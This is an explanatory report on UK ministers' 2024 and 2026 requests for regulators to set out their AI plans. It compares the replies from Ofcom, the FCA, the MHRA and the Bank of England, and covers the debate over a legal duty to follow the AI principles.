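In January 2026, ministers wrote to regulators asking them to set out their plans for AI, the second such request in two years. Neither request had legal force. The first, in February 2024, was mainly about risks and regulators' ability to deal with them.

### What ministers asked for in 2024

Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, asked Ofcom on 1 February to publish a strategic update by 30 April. She wrote that an independent regulator was "best placed to determine its form and substance", and that it could point to material it had already published. DSIT summarised what it hoped to see under four headings:

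- the steps the regulator was taking in line with the white paper
- the AI risks in its field, and what it was doing about them
- its present capability compared with what it needed
- its plans for the next 12 months

In a more detailed annex, Donelan asked each regulator about its AI capability, including the number of people working on AI, the budget for it and the skills required, with figures if possible. She also asked about overlaps with other regulators.

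In *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, Donelan and Badenoch (2024) sent the Competition and Markets Authority almost the same annex on 14 February. They left out Donelan's earlier warning to Ofcom that a legal duty to consider the five principles might become necessary, and instead asked about the opportunities of AI as well as its risks.

DSIT named 14 bodies it had asked to publish their approach: 13 regulators and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which was part of the business department. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, counted 12 published plans on the day of the deadline. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) listed 13 a day later, including those from the Bank of England and the exams regulator Ofqual. The only body missing was the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which oversees the safety of most consumer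 goods and would deal with a dangerous AI toy, for example.

### What three regulators published

Ofcom (2024) published its update on 26 March, more than a month before the deadline. The FCA published its *AI Update* on 22 April. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) on the day of the deadline.

| Requested content | Ofcom | FCA | MHRA |
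|---|---|---|---|
| Steps so far | Draft codes on illegal online content; a note telling broadcasters that they answer for any AI-generated material they use | A comparison of its existing rules with each of the five principles | Reforms that will put many AI medical devices in a higher risk class |
| Risks | Deepfakes and other synthetic media; personalised content and prices; attacks on networks | Biased treatment of customers; dependence on a few big technology suppliers | Bias against women, ethnic minorities and poorer people; problems in how people use a device |
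| Capability | Over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI | Recruitment of over 75 data scientists | About 3 full-time staff on AI medical devices, with a forecast of about 7.5 in 2024–25 |
| Next 12 months | Research on testing AI models and detecting synthetic media; work on online safety codes | A third survey of machine learning in finance, with the Bank of England | The AI Airlock, a supervised test scheme for AI devices; new guidance by spring 2025 |

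The FCA had the strongest evidence for regulating AI with existing law. In larger financial firms, a named senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, including any AI it uses. A customer who objects to an AI decision about a loan can complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA's rules covered transparency less directly. The FCA conceded that they do not specifically address whether an AI system can be explained, and relied instead on general duties to deal with customers openly and give them clear information.

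The MHRA said that many AI products were in the lowest risk class for medical devices, so manufacturers could sell them without an independent assessment. The principles could not solve this problem, so the government had to change the regulations. The MHRA had an advantage over CAIRF because manufacturers must report safety incidents to it and anyone can report a concern through its Yellow Card scheme.

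The staff figures are hard to compare. Ofcom counted experts in its data and technology teams, while the FCA counted data scientists it had hired, who might work on anything from scam websites to sanctions checks. The MHRA's figure of three covers only staff regulating AI devices and excludes about 15 others who worked on AI in its own services. The MHRA paid for two of the three posts from £10 million it had received in the 2023 budget, separate from the £10 million DSIT promised to regulators in 2024.

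None of the three regulators gave a total budget for AI or clearly said how far its capability fell short of its needs. The MHRA came closest by forecasting that its small team would more than double. The FCA repeated the government's question about capability and need, then described its recruitment and its test facilities for firms. Ofcom said it continually reviewed its skills. DSIT needed good answers about capability more than about anything else it had asked, because it was about to decide which regulators to fund.

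Lawyers at Osborne Clarke, in a round-up on the legal news site Mondaq (2024), found "wide variation" in how engaged the regulators were with AI. The exercise made that variation public, but each regulator was reporting on itself and had reasons both to exaggerate its weaknesses and to play them down. Admitting a weakness might bring in money, or it might bring criticism from MPs and encourage companies to test the regulator's limits. DSIT said it would review the updates, but it doesn't seem to have published an assessment of them.

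Self-reporting is also a poor way to find risks that fall between regulators. Ministers wrote to the ICO and the EHRC but not to the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, the third body in the white paper's recruitment example. CAIRF was supposed to look at risks across regulators. Ofcom reported that it had discussed with the government how regulators might work with CAIRF, which suggests that they were still settling the arrangements six months after the team was founded.

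### The argument over a legal duty

The legal duty that DSIT had expected to add later would have required regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. A regulator under such a duty must properly consider the principles when it uses its powers, but can still decide that other things matter more. The duty would not give it new powers.

The argument for the duty is that regulators already have legal duties and limited time, so a minister's request is likely to come second. The FCA, for example, has a statutory objective to support Britain's competitiveness and growth, but follows the AI principles only as a matter of policy. A duty would put the principles into law, and a court could step in if a regulator ignored them. Regulators would lose little flexibility, because "due regard" leaves the final decision to them. Most respondents to the consultation agreed that the duty would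 clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates while keeping the approach flexible.

DSIT replied that it was still building the framework and might need to change it, which would be harder once it was in law. It also pointed out that several regulators were already acting without a legal duty, so compulsion would add little for now. Some respondents feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. The concern about resources is sound, since a legal duty would not give a team of three at the MHRA any more capacity. But the same team would struggle with a voluntary request, so this is an argument for more funding.

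Critics of the voluntary approach doubted that anyone could enforce the principles without a basis in law. About a third of respondents thought even the duty would be too weak without further legal measures, and many wanted stronger powers for regulators, including powers to investigate. A regulator that can't make a company explain its model gains little from a duty to consider transparency. Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, wrote that the government's regulatory architecture was still "under construction". He was criticising the government's claims of progress, but his point also gives some support to DSIT's view that it was too early to fix the framework in law.

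DSIT seemed undecided about the duty. In one paragraph of the February 2024 response it still anticipated introducing the duty after a trial period, but in the next it promised only to evaluate whether one was necessary. The strategic updates were meant to inform that decision. They were a weak test because DSIT had chosen regulators for which AI was already important and asked them for something fairly easy. Thirteen replies out of 14 is a good result, but writing a report is much easier than taking a large AI company to court.

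Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill that would have put the principles into law and created a central AI authority. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, the bill had passed the Lords by June 2024 but fell before MPs could debate it. Lord Holmes planned to reintroduce it.

Labour's planned legislation targeted the companies developing the most powerful models. Feryal Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most other AI at the point of use, a position close to the previous government's. Discussion of the duty on regulators seems to have stopped, and there is no sign that it had become law by late 2026.

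### The review of powers and the steering committee

DSIT also used a review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits to find out whether they needed new law. The review had no end date, so there was no way to tell whether it was late. Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed the plan in the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

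In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to publish the results "to determine whether regulators require new powers", as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported. The MPs also said the next government should be ready to legislate if there were gaps, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

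Whittaker's summary of the new government's reply, from January 2025, does not mention publishing the review, and the review does not seem to have come out since. Officials may have finished it without publishing it, or dropped it after the election.

Some of the evidence for such a review was already public in the strategic updates. The MHRA had explained why its device rules needed to change. The FCA had described a proposed regime for companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. If many banks came to depend on the same AI supplier, the Treasury could bring that supplier under the regime. A published review could have compared gaps like these across sectors and shown which regulators had a solution.

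The steering committee was due by spring 2024, but on 1 May the UK government was still describing "proposals for a steering committee". It is unclear whether the committee ever met. The four DRCF members could manage without it because they were already working together on fairness in algorithms and on the market for companies that audit algorithms. The committee would have mattered more to the bodies on DSIT's list that were outside the DRCF, such as the EHRC and the Health and Safety Executive.

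### The second request, in January 2026

On 28 January 2026, technology secretary Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, who had moved to the business department, asked regulators to publish a plan by May (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They called economic growth "a top priority" and described AI as an immediate opportunity to raise productivity.

They suggested that regulators publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI and adapt their approval processes to products that keep changing after approval. They also suggested that regulators consider whether to make anonymised or synthetic data available to developers. Regulators could also set up sandboxes where uncertainty about the rules was holding companies back.

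All of this could be useful. For example, a process designed to approve a finished device does not fit well with a medical AI system that its maker updates every month. But Kendall and Kyle left out two of the main questions from 2024. They did not ask for an analysis of AI risks or a comparison of each regulator's capability with its needs. They also omitted the five principles. They still mentioned safety, but mainly as a condition for growth, since people would need confidence in AI before they adopted it.

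The new request was tougher in one respect, because Kendall and Kyle wanted a report every year with "transparent metrics" and lessons learned, whereas Donelan had asked for a single update. The reports were to cover how regulation had enabled innovation and growth. A regulator could meet this requirement by counting faster approvals and new products, without giving any figures on complaints, harm or enforcement.

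The list of recipients had also changed. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) named 19 regulators in sectors where the department thought AI had the most potential. Ten of them had been covered in 2024, counting the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The nine additions included the Civil Aviation Authority, the Environment Agency and the Care Quality Commission. Ofcom, the EHRC, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Office for Product Safety and Standards were no longer on the list. The EHRC's absence is the most striking, because bias had been one of the government's standard examples of AI risk.

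At least two of the 19 replied by the deadline. Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied for the Bank and the PRA on 1 April. They planned to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and look more closely at its risks, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. They also cast some doubt on whether regulation was holding firms back. Respondents to a 2022 survey had seen no particular regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, the financial news site FIN reported. They worried more about differences between countries' regulators and about relying on other companies' models and data. The survey may not reflect firms' experience with newer systems.

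The ICO (2026) published its reply on 29 May. It reported progress on a June 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics and promised further work on consumers' trust in AI. Other regulators on the list may have published plans too.

Ofcom (2026) published a new strategy on 4 June, subtitled "Enabling safe and secure AI adoption", although ministers had not included it among the 19. Wiggin's *Ofcom publishes Strategic Approach to AI* linked the document to the government's call and noted that Ofcom planned research on trust and AI chatbots. Ofcom (2025) had also published an update the year before. This record supports DSIT's original view that a regulator can keep reporting on AI without a legal duty, at least when it has as many AI experts as Ofcom, which has about 60.
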